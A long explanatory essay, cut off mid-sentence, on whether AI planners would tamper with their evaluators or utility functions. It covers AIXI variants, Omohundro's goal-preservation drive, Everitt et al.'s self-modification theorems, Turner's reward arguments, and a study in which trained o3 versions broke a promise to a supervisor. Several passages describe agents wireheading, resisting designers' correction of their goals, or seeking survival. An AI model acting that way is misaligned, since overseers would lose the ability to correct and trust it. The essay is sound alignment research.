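Wyeth and Hutter propose a more direct approach, joint AIXI. AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the observations that follow, whereas joint AIXI predicts both, treating them as one sequence produced by the same underlying rules. It then plans using the resulting beliefs about how the world responds to its actions.

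Theorists had usually assumed that this approach fails, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can. They consider a very simple environment that copies the agent's action, giving a reward of 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. The probability that AIXI assigns to it never falls below a fixed positive number, because AIXI always gives some weight to the copying rule. Joint AIXI differs because it also judges hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis can gain weight without being right about the rewards.

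This failure requires an adversary to pick the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence that causes it. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

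A related agent, Self-AIXI, keeps separate beliefs about its environment and about its own policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the original attempt to prove that Self-AIXI becomes optimal made unjustified assumptions, and suggests fixing this by having the agent occasionally explore at random.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case closer to physical interference, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer, making it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions rather than predicting them. Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" combines a reflective oracle with joint predictions and plans only one step ahead. It predicts its later actions from experience, so it could learn that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms.

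This self-prediction can keep an agent from taking a good action. Wyeth describes an agent that could reach a better island by swimming but has never swum. If it is not sure that it would swim once in the water rather than let itself sink, it may never jump in. Wyeth offered a proof that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the theorem as broken. Also, the radiation in this model corrupts only the robot's actions. The calculation that ranks those actions stays outside the model, so the robot can learn that it will act badly but cannot represent damage to its evaluator.

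In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) place the agent more fully in the world. Their agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. They construct the set of possible universes to include the agent's own behaviour, which joint AIXI's beliefs do not, so the agent can treat its choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to make the same choice, and so has a reason to cooperate.

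The same link between actions and beliefs can trap the agent in its usual policy. If it believes that departing from that policy would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it never departs and never finds out whether it was right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the best response. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the beliefs it starts with, much as Orseau and Ring's best program depends on ρ.

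Their agent still receives its reward as part of what it observes. Meulemans and colleagues also state that their requirements for a theory of embedded intelligence do not cover cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. They leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its goal structure while staying aligned with the goals of its previous version.

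## The case that judging futures by present goals removes the motive

Many theorists believe that a planner has no motive to tamper with its evaluator, because it can foresee that an altered evaluator would steer its later choices away from its present goal. The argument assumes current-utility evaluation, in which the planner scores every imagined future with the utility function it holds now, even if its evaluator has changed in that future. Orseau and Ring's equation ranks whole programs from outside, but a planner can do current-utility evaluation itself, using the evaluator it already has.

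### Omohundro's drive to preserve goals

The best-known version of the argument is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers counteract them. One of these drives is to protect the utility function from change.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) derives this drive from the drive towards self-improvement. When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps it for as long as it runs, but a subtle shift in its goals could make it act badly, by its present standard, for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study its own workings before it edits them. It also has reason to state its goals explicitly, because later versions will make their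 own edits and need those goals to guide them.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's website, similarly argues that a system that aims to play good chess should oppose any new goal that would make it play less.

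Such a system might still accept a new goal if refusing would be worse by its present goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes bargains of this kind. A very poor system might take payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

Omohundro's talk also lists three circumstances in which a system would change its utility function unprompted. All three arise because the function has a physical representation.

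- The function might refer to its own representation. If a system's utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, its best plan is to overwrite that function.
- The function might take up a lot of storage. The system could then gain by deleting parts that it never expects to use.
- Other agents might be able to inspect the function. A system could add a taste for costly revenge and show it to its rivals, who would then be less likely to attack. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

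Omohundro regards these as odd cases, but the self-referring utility function matters because a system with that function judges the future by its present goal and still tampers. Judging futures by the present goal removes the motive only if that goal concerns something other than the evaluator.

How widely the drive applies is also disputed. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards certain choices but do not guarantee them. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires but not towards self-preservation. His analysis concerns what an agent with an unknown goal would probably do. A designer who knows a planner's utility function can work out directly whether tampering would serve it.

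### The Gödel machine's rule for rewriting its goal

Five years before Omohundro's paper, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) built a similar test into the design of a self-rewriting program. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. The proofs use axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, initial program and utility function, which is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

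The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

u(state with the switch on) > u(state with the switch off).

The switch is a single bit. If the bit is on, control passes to the new program, which may rewrite almost everything in memory, including the proof searcher and the axioms that define utility. Otherwise, the machine keeps its current program and continues searching.

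Both sides of the inequality use the present utility function. Suppose a rewrite would replace the utility axioms with ones that give every outcome the highest score. That score would not enter the inequality, which depends on how much of the original utility the rewritten machine's behaviour would bring. Since the rewritten machine would have no reason to pursue the original goal, the rewrite would normally fail the test. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's own conclusion from a later paper, that any rewrite of the utility function must be provably "useful according to the present utility function".

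Schmidhuber also considers a relaxed rule, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. It could then replace its utility axioms with different ones that lead to equally good behaviour.

Neither rule protects the information that goes into the utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two memory cells receive the input "11", and he assumes that only external inputs can change those cells. If the machine could write to the cells itself, it might be able to prove that filling them with 1s would raise its utility. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's remark that a Gödel machine would still use a delusion box.

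### The function and whatever the module outputs

Omohundro uses a chess robot to show how much depends on the wording of a goal. The robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can skip the chess and increase the number directly. Omohundro says the problem goes away if the utility function refers to what the designer wants to happen in the world.

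In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considers a similar choice of goal and argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey describes one alternative, the observation-utility maximiser. Its designers give it a function U that assigns a utility to each possible history of actions and observations, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. It has no reward signal to predict or seize. Dewey then extends the design to agents that are uncertain which utility function is right.

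Abram Demski, one of the two writers of *Embedded Agency*, explained in a 2017 essay, *Stable Pointers to Value*, why this arrangement removes the motive to tamper. Suppose we put the code for U in a module. We could connect the module to a planner in either of two ways:

- Planner A picks the action that maximises E[the number the module will output].
- Planner B picks the action that maximises E[U(h)], where h is the predicted history and U is the function now in the module.

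Planner A treats the module as part of the world and predicts its output. If it predicts that rewiring the module would raise the output, rewiring scores well. Planner B runs the module on each predicted history. It scores a future with a rewired module using the module as it is today, so the rewired module's higher output doesn't raise the score.

Demski compares this to the distinction between using and mentioning a word. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. Planner B uses the function in the module, while Planner A's goal only mentions it as "whatever the module outputs", a description that will fit a different function once someone changes the module.

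As long as the module works properly, planner A's prediction of its output equals U(h), so the two planners agree on the score of each plan. They disagree only about futures in which the module has changed. A designer who watched both of them play chess could not tell them apart until one found a way to reach the module.

The goal seeker in Ring and Orseau's formula is a type B planner, because it scores the results of every rewrite with its original utility function. Yampolskiy's suggested "meta-goal" of fulfilling goals in general would make a planner type A.

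Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives methamphetamine addiction as a human example. Hibbard expects that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife and others close to him. He cares about these now, so he counts the change as a bad consequence, even though his future self might not.

### Hibbard's proof

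In the 2012 paper on model-based utility functions, Hibbard turned the argument into a formal result, Proposition 4. Hibbard's agent follows a policy that makes two choices at each step: an action, and the policy that will make the next pair of choices. It may keep its present policy or install another. The value of a policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′),

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π chooses after h, and ha′ is the history extended by that action. The last term is an average over the observations that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's own policy, π*, always chooses the combination of action and next policy that has the highest value.

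Proposition 4 states that π* always chooses itself as the next policy. Hibbard makes three assumptions:

- The discount factor γ is the same at every step.
- The environment can neither read nor write the program for π*.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement in value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent could do strictly better by handing over to another policy, π′. Then π′ must be worth more than π* after at least one possible next observation. Let h′ be the history that includes this observation. Each policy's value at h′ is the same utility, u(h′), plus γ times the value of whatever that policy chooses next. Cancelling u(h′) and γ shows that π′ must make a better choice at h′ than π* does. But by definition π* makes the best available choice after every history, so no such π′ can exist.

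The cancellation works because the same function u scores h′ whichever policy the agent follows. If a newly installed evaluator scored the histories after its installation, the two utilities could differ and the proof would fail at this step.

Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions, even though doing so changes how it chooses. It learns a better prediction model by looking back at its history, and the formula for its beliefs already provides for this. It cannot judge the better model by looking forward with its existing one.

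Under the strict-improvement assumption, an agent changes its policy only if the new one seems better, so it keeps its current policy in a tie. Hibbard defends this assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. But the assumption leaves open what an agent without this rule would do if a different policy seemed exactly as good.

### Three ways to score a future with a changed evaluator

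Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter took up that question in 2016, in the paper that introduced the chess agent with the buggy interface. In their model, each action again has two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by making a chess move. The other sets either the agent's next policy or its next utility function, and the agent stays unmodified if it chooses the one it already has.

A policy cannot choose among all possible policies, because each policy would include choices of later policies, and the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. The model therefore names some policies, which could be computer programs, and the agent can install any named policy.

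Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A standard learning algorithm responds differently to the same situation as it gains experience, but the rule that maps its complete history to its next action stays fixed.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make any modification in the model at any time. They reason that if an agent with this much freedom refrains from harmful changes, agents with fewer opportunities will too. They also assume that modifications affect the agent's observations only through its later actions, and that the utility function scores only events in the world, not the modifications themselves. These assumptions rule out Omohundro's self-referring function and displaying vengefulness to rivals.

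They then compare three kinds of agent. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whichever utility function it has at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a modification will change its later actions.

Let hₜ be the history up to and including step t, uₜ the utility function in place when the agent chooses its action at step t, and uₜ₊₁ the function that this action installs. The agents maximise these quantities:

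- Hedonistic: E_present[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ·uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Ignorant: E_present[uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Realistic: E_installed[uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

E_present is the expected value if the agent's present policy chose every later action. E_installed is the expected value if each action comes from the policy in place at the time.

| Agent | What scores a future step | Who the agent expects to act then | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
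|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function in place by then | Its present policy, though foresight would not change the result | Encourages it | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present function | Its present policy | None | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | The present function | The policy in place by then | Discourages it | Resisting changes by its designers |

Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring's formula for self-modifying agents and Hibbard's are both equivalent to the realistic one. They expect agents built on a dualistic view of the world, like AIXI, to typically be ignorant, because such agents do not represent their actions as affecting themselves.

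### The chess agent's choice

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chess agent scores 0.6 per step by its original utility function as long as it keeps playing well. Once its evaluator always returns 1, every move looks equally good to it, and its careless play scores only 0.1 per step by the original function. The agent is about to make a good move and must decide whether to replace its utility function in the same step.

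Without the replacement, all three agents expect 0.6 a step for ever, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

The hedonistic agent uses the new function to score the future after the replacement. It expects a score of 1 at every step, including the current one, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 is more than 6, it tampers.

The ignorant agent scores that future with its original function but predicts that it will keep playing well. It again gets 0.6 a step, so both options total 6 and it has no reason to prefer either.

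The realistic agent predicts the careless play. It expects 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one. The later moves are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, counted from the next step, so the plan is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

Since 1.5 is less than 6, the realistic agent leaves its evaluator alone. The constant score of 1 doesn't enter this calculation, so a replacement that returned a million would do no better. The plan's value depends on how well the agent would play afterwards. If later play earned x a step by the original function, the plan would be worth 0.6 + 9x, which is less than 6 whenever x is below 0.6.

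Under the same rule, a real planner with a limited search would make some modifications to itself. A faster search that raised later play to 0.7 a step would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9, so the planner would install it. The agent in the 2016 model already plays as well as possible, so no modification could improve its play. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every self-modifying policy, there is a policy without self-modification that takes the same actions in the world and has the same realistic value, so a realistic agent never needs to modify itself to get a better result.

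### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 14 states that the policy of always installing a function that returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever the agent does in the world. The proof is that this policy scores 1 at every step and so reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly foresees how a modification will change its behaviour, because the new function will return 1 for any behaviour.

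Theorem 14 shows only that no other policy beats tampering, so another policy could do equally well. If the chess agent could already score 1 at every step, it would expect a total of 10 whether or not it tampered, and would be indifferent. But any hedonistic agent that expects to fall short of the maximum without tampering has a reason to tamper.

Once such an agent has tampered, its original goal no longer guides what it does. Everitt and colleagues think the worst case is an agent that cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, which could be hard to stop. The agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

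Theorem 15 states that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the modification they make at a given step. An ignorant agent therefore has no motive either to tamper or to avoid tampering, so any small advantage could decide whether it tampers. An ignorant robot might take the shortest route across a field to save a few seconds, even if that route would wreck its computer, because it would expect to carry on as usual afterwards.

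Theorem 16 is the main positive result. It concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy, π₁, is optimal by its original utility function, u₁. The agent may replace its policy many times, and πₜ is the policy in charge at step t. Let Q₁(h, a) be the realistic expected value, by u₁, of taking action a after the history h. The theorem states that

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that can arise from the agent's own choices. However often the agent has modified itself, its next action is exactly as good, by its original goal, as the action its initial policy would have chosen.

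The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the first step and that it carries over from each step to the next:

1. At the first step π₁ itself is in charge, and it acts optimally by assumption.
2. Suppose that πₜ acts optimally at step t. Its action includes the choice of the next policy, πₜ₊₁.
3. Suppose that πₜ₊₁ would make a worse choice than π₁ after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing πₜ₊₁.
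4. The agent could have made the same chess move and installed π₁ instead, which would have been worth more. So πₜ did not act optimally after all, which contradicts step 2.
5. Therefore πₜ₊₁ acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

The flaw in step 3 can be tiny. Suppose a new policy plays perfectly except after one board description, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, when it makes a blunder that loses 2 units of utility. Installing the policy lowers the value of the plan by 0.9 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0018. An agent that calculates exactly would reject the policy for that reason, although a machine that only estimates values might miss the loss.

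The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach. The new policy might choose poor actions in situations that the agent's own earlier actions rule out, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this should never affect what the agent does.

They conclude that the drive Omohundro described arises only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The chess agent shows why both conditions matter. Without foresight, its options would tie instead of scoring 1.5 and 6, and if it used its future utility function, it would have a reason to tamper.

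### What the 2016 result adds to Hibbard's

Hibbard proves that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy is harmless, even if the agent breaks ties at random. Everitt and colleagues consider Theorem 16 more relevant to safety, because designers want to know that things cannot go wrong, and Hibbard's result shows only that a good outcome is possible.

They also observe that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant chess agent that changes only for a strict improvement would score both options at 6 and keep its utility function. Its rule for ties would keep it safe, even though it did not understand what the replacement would do. Theorem 16 does not depend on such a rule, because for a realistic agent a harmful replacement always scores strictly lower.

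Hibbard also assumes that an optimal policy exists. It might not when an agent has infinitely many possible modifications to choose from, since there might always be a better one. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists in their model, and that if it has no name, they can give it one so that the agent can install it.

### "If and only if"

Everitt and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. Theorem 16 supports the "if", but the "only if" is a much stronger claim because it means every other design is unsafe.

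Theorems 14 and 15 show only that two rival designs can fail, and a remark after Theorem 14 extends that theorem to hedonistic agents with foresight. Under the paper's assumptions, this covers every combination of present or future utility with or without foresight, but agents can be designed in other ways. The ignorant agent with a rule against changing in a tie lacks foresight and still does not tamper.

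A utility function could also penalise self-modification, which Everitt and colleagues mention as an easy way to prevent dangerous changes. With a large enough penalty, an ignorant agent would no longer be indifferent, since it would lose utility by modifying itself and expect nothing in return. The penalty would not restrain a hedonistic agent, which could remove it by switching to a utility function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prefer to do without penalties because some modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

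The paper concludes with three more modest claims, one for each theorem: an agent unaware of self-modification may modify itself by accident, a hedonistic agent has an incentive to modify itself, and a realistic agent will not do so. The theorems support the first two, but the third goes slightly beyond Theorem 16, which allows a realistic agent to modify itself in ways that lose it no utility. For example, it could replace its utility function with one that gives every history half the original score, which would leave the order of its preferences and the set of best actions unchanged. This harmless change would still count as evaluator tampering, defined as making the device compute a different function.

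"Harmless" here also means only that the agent goes on serving its original utility function as well as it can, which does not help if that function is bad. The agent would resist designers who tried to correct the function, and it might remove its own ability to learn better goals. Everitt and colleagues add that it might stop exploring. Designers often make an agent try unpromising actions now and then so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. These experiments usually lower the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop making them.

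The theorem also does not prevent an agent from faking its observations, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. It assumes, too, that the agent knows what each modification would do. Within these limits, an ideal planner that has a goal about the world and judges every future by that goal has no motive to make its evaluator serve the goal less well, because no optimal plan includes such a change.

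### The same idea in reinforcement learners

In their work on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021), Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learners under the name "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and an ordinary learner may gain by altering that program because it maximises the rewards it will observe. An agent that uses current-RF optimisation predicts future states of the world and scores them with the reward function in place at the time of the decision. In the paper's running example, an agent on a grid pushes objects into a goal area and receives the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. Suppose it could deliver either one diamond, or five rocks after editing the program to count rocks as diamonds. An ordinary learner would compare a reward of 1 with a reward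 of 5 and edit the program, whereas an agent that used the current function would compare 1 with −5 and deliver the diamond. Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to its reward. Scoring with the current function removes the direct arrow from the later reward function to the reward. The later function can still affect the reward through the agent's own later actions, so an agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep the function as it is.

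## The view that the question assumes the wrong kind of agent

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that an agent that ranks possible futures by an explicit score is a poor model of what reinforcement learning produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that training shapes an agent's habits of thought rather than making it want a high score. If so, a trained agent need not contain a single evaluator whose output it seeks, and it would gain nothing by altering one. He also argues that agents that do search for highly scored plans would go wrong even if they never touched their own hardware.

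### What reward does during training

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. A model-free agent acts without using a world model to predict results.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At that moment the robot's network is processing the trash and the can, so the press strengthens routines such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Calling the press a "reward" suggests that the robot wants it, so Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead, since the press only changes how the network will respond next time. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press buttons, and none of the habits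 it has acquired so far gives it a reason to want that.

Training selects for high reward, but this gives no special support to the claim that it produces agents that pursue reward. Turner notes that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their aim. If the robot gets a reward exactly when trash reaches the can, a robot that wants trash in the can earns the same reward in training as one that wants reward, so training selects just as strongly for either. If the can is also the only red object in the room, the same holds for a robot that heads for red objects.

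Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that an agent to which such a proof applied would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. He doubts that the proofs apply to real agents, because they require the agent to try every action at least once, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

A more capable robot that plans how to get trash put away could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that less trash would then reach the can. Turner is applying the same reasoning as Omohundro and Everitt and colleagues to a goal that emerged in training. The reasoning has a similar side effect. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. It might therefore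 interfere with its training machinery without wanting any reward.

Turner allows that someone may gradually come to care about reward for its own sake, for example if eating pizza reinforces the thought of how rewarding it will be. He expects intelligent trained agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive. He also accepts that AIXI would kill people and wirehead for ever, but he does not think real trained systems approach AIXI as they improve.

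Critics on LessWrong have objected that Turner's argument about training covers only a narrow class of learners. AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through future positions, does optimise a score. The maze robot that Zhang and colleagues built is a clearer example, because its engineers wrote both the distance calculation and the search that minimises that distance. Turner's argument has little bearing on such a machine, which has an evaluator by design.

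### Plans that the evaluator overrates

Turner's second argument does apply to explicit planners. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner, 2022) considers a designer who wants diamonds and builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. The agent then looks for the plan with the highest grade. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some of them will get a high grade only because the grader misjudges them. In one of Turner's examples, the grader is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. He argues that some plan would impair their thinking and make them give it a huge grade.

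Ordinary errors cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each truly worth 5. Its evaluator is right on average, but each score is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, so every plan scores either 7 or 3. The probability that at least one plan scores 7 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The planner picks a plan with the highest score, so it almost always expects 7 and gets 5. If an eleventh plan were worth 6 and the evaluator scored it correctly, the planner would nearly always pass it over for an overrated one.

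Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a comment on the website Arbital, distinguishes it from adversarial inputs, which exploit a particular weakness in an evaluator. Adversarial inputs require a large and flexible space of possibilities, while the winner's curse needs only noise and many options.

A wider search makes rare but large mistakes more important. Suppose that sound plans never score above 8, but one plan in 1,000 is worthless but scores 10. A planner that considers ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding a worthless one, which it will choose. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. A search that moves towards high scores, as the maze robot's does, could find a worthless plan much faster.

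In these examples, the evaluator computes the same function before and after the planner acts, and the planner need not be able to reach it. Current-utility evaluation does not help, because the error is in the present evaluator. A more accurate evaluator would reduce the overrating, but a planner that wants its evaluator to output a high number and can rewire it would still have a motive to do so.

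Whether an error makes the planner worse off by its own standard depends on where the error is. If its world model predicts diamonds that never appear, the planner gets less of what its utility function rewards. If the prediction is right but the utility function counts glass as diamond, the planner gets what its function rewards, even though the designer wanted real diamonds.

A commenter on Turner's essay complained that it switched between a grader in the outside world, which an agent could manipulate physically, and a grader inside the agent's head. Turner replied that none of his arguments required physical manipulation. His agent maximises the grader as a mathematical function of the plan, much as Demski's planner B does, so it can have this fault without any motive to tamper.

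### Whether an agent can plan without chasing high scores

Turner's remedy is to avoid making high grades the agent's aim. He imagines a mother who can choose what her child will care about. A child who cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work gains by finding ways to fool her, while a child who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her. The second child still makes plans, and may compare a few of them by a rough feeling of how good they are, but he does not search for the plan that would produce the strongest feeling. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans himself.

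The second child also has a reason to avoid plans that might fool his own judgement, since they would bring him less of what he wants. Another commenter extends this point to machines. An agent could predict that if it generated every possible plan and picked the one with the top score, a misleading plan would win, and so it could reject that way of searching. This seems right for errors that the agent would regard as errors, such as false predictions. But the argument gives the agent no reason to avoid a plan that its utility function correctly scores as excellent but its designer would hate.

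Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned whether the remedy removes the problem or only reduces it. He argued that an agent that rules out some plans and picks the best of the rest can still come across a misleading plan. People search far less widely than Turner's imagined agent, yet they fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a human society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner accepted that such ideas sometimes mislead people, and said he now considered dangerous thoughts more common than he had assumed. But he maintained that an agent that may stumble on a misleading plan is very different from an agent that is looking for one.

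Dai also worried about competition, since an AI that does not search for the best plan might lose to one that does. Turner thought the exhaustive searcher would be at a disadvantage, because it would waste effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Neither offered evidence about real systems. The commenter who had raised the point about physical graders thought that if planning turns out to be useful, somebody will have to work out how to do it safely. Turner replied that he did not want to avoid planning but had no proposal for getting "the benefits of search without the risks".

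### The exchange between Turner and Demski

Turner made his first argument to Demski in October 2022, in the comments on Demski's 2017 essay about connecting an evaluator to a planner. He rejected the idea that reinforcement learners seek reward by definition. Demski replied that feedback alone cannot penalise a system that has learned to aim at the source of its feedback.

For example, suppose the trash robot has somehow learned to aim at whatever makes the trainer press the button. It puts trash in the can because this gets the button pressed, and each press strengthens that aim, just as it would strengthen a liking for tidy rooms in a robot that had one. If the trainer catches it hiding trash under a rug and withholds the press, the robot may learn only that hiding trash there does not work.

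Turner's and Demski's claims are largely compatible. Turner argues that reward need not create an aim of getting reward, and Demski argues that reward will not reliably remove that aim once it exists. They differ more sharply on whether the order of events in training matters. Turner expects a robot to start caring about trash before it understands the button, and then to refuse to press the button once it understands it. He therefore recommends keeping the button out of the robot's reach until then, much as parents should keep cocaine away from children too young to understand addiction. Demski does not accept that the order makes this difference.

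Language models pose a problem for Turner's argument about order because they learn to predict huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since said that he no longer endorses the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would come too late to become central, and that he now considers reward-seeking more likely. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to a finished task.

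### Whether trained models pursue their scores

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to examine when training would favour reasoning about reward. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that rely on habits specific to the task. Either approach could eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more the AI uses it. Improvements in one kind of task partly carry over to others.

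With a single kind of task, reasoning about reward outcompetes the specific habits if it starts out more effective and they do not catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than they do. More kinds of task tend to favour it, because asking what the grader will check can help with all of them, whereas a habit of picking up trash does not help an agent write a sonnet. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific habits, with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it was very rare at first. Turner had mentioned this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that varied training also selects for agents that simply do the rewarded tasks.

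The essay describes its assumptions as unrealistic and defines reward-seeking broadly. One commenter described a health coach rewarded according to the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The coach might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise endlessly, or give helpful advice. The essay's author replied that even the helpful coach could be a reward-seeker if it gave the advice after reasoning about how it would be graded. The result therefore does not predict that varied training leads to tampering.

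Evidence from a real training run suggests that some language models do act on what they think their graders want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that they needed for a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

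The wider gap in the late version counts against any claim that training leaves a model indifferent to how it is scored. It is weaker evidence against Turner's claim, which concerns agents that value reward above all else. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, but they agree with Demski that both kinds are hard to correct. A model that correctly anticipates the grader gets high reward, so training cannot penalise its reason for behaving well.

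They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader. When researchers steered the model's internal activity against these representations, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So at least one trained model represents the process that scores it and acts on that representation. But the grader is outside the model, and representing it is not evidence that the model has an evaluator of its own.

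## Whether the planner can reach its evaluator and foresee the effects

The argument from present goals assumes that the planner knows what every modification would do before making any. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, and would like the agent to learn about modifications from experience. An agent that learns this way could destroy its evaluator without any motive to do so.

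### Learning what a modification does

The Mars rover in Everitt and colleagues' paper counts as self-modifying because crashing into a rock changes how it will choose its later actions. A rover with a perfect model of itself would steer around the rock. A rover that didn't know how much impact its computer could withstand might hit the rock, even if it judged every possible future by its current goal. The paper's "ignorant" agent, which doesn't account for self-modification, might hit the rock even if it knew how much impact its computer could withstand.

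Uncertainty can also make a harmful modification look like a good bet. Take the chess agent again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an expected score of 0.6 a step, worth 6 in total. It finds an undocumented command in the text interface. The command might speed up its search, which would raise its later play to 0.7 a step, or it might replace the evaluator with one that always returns 1, which would lower its later play to 0.1 a step. If q is the probability of the replacement, trying the command is worth

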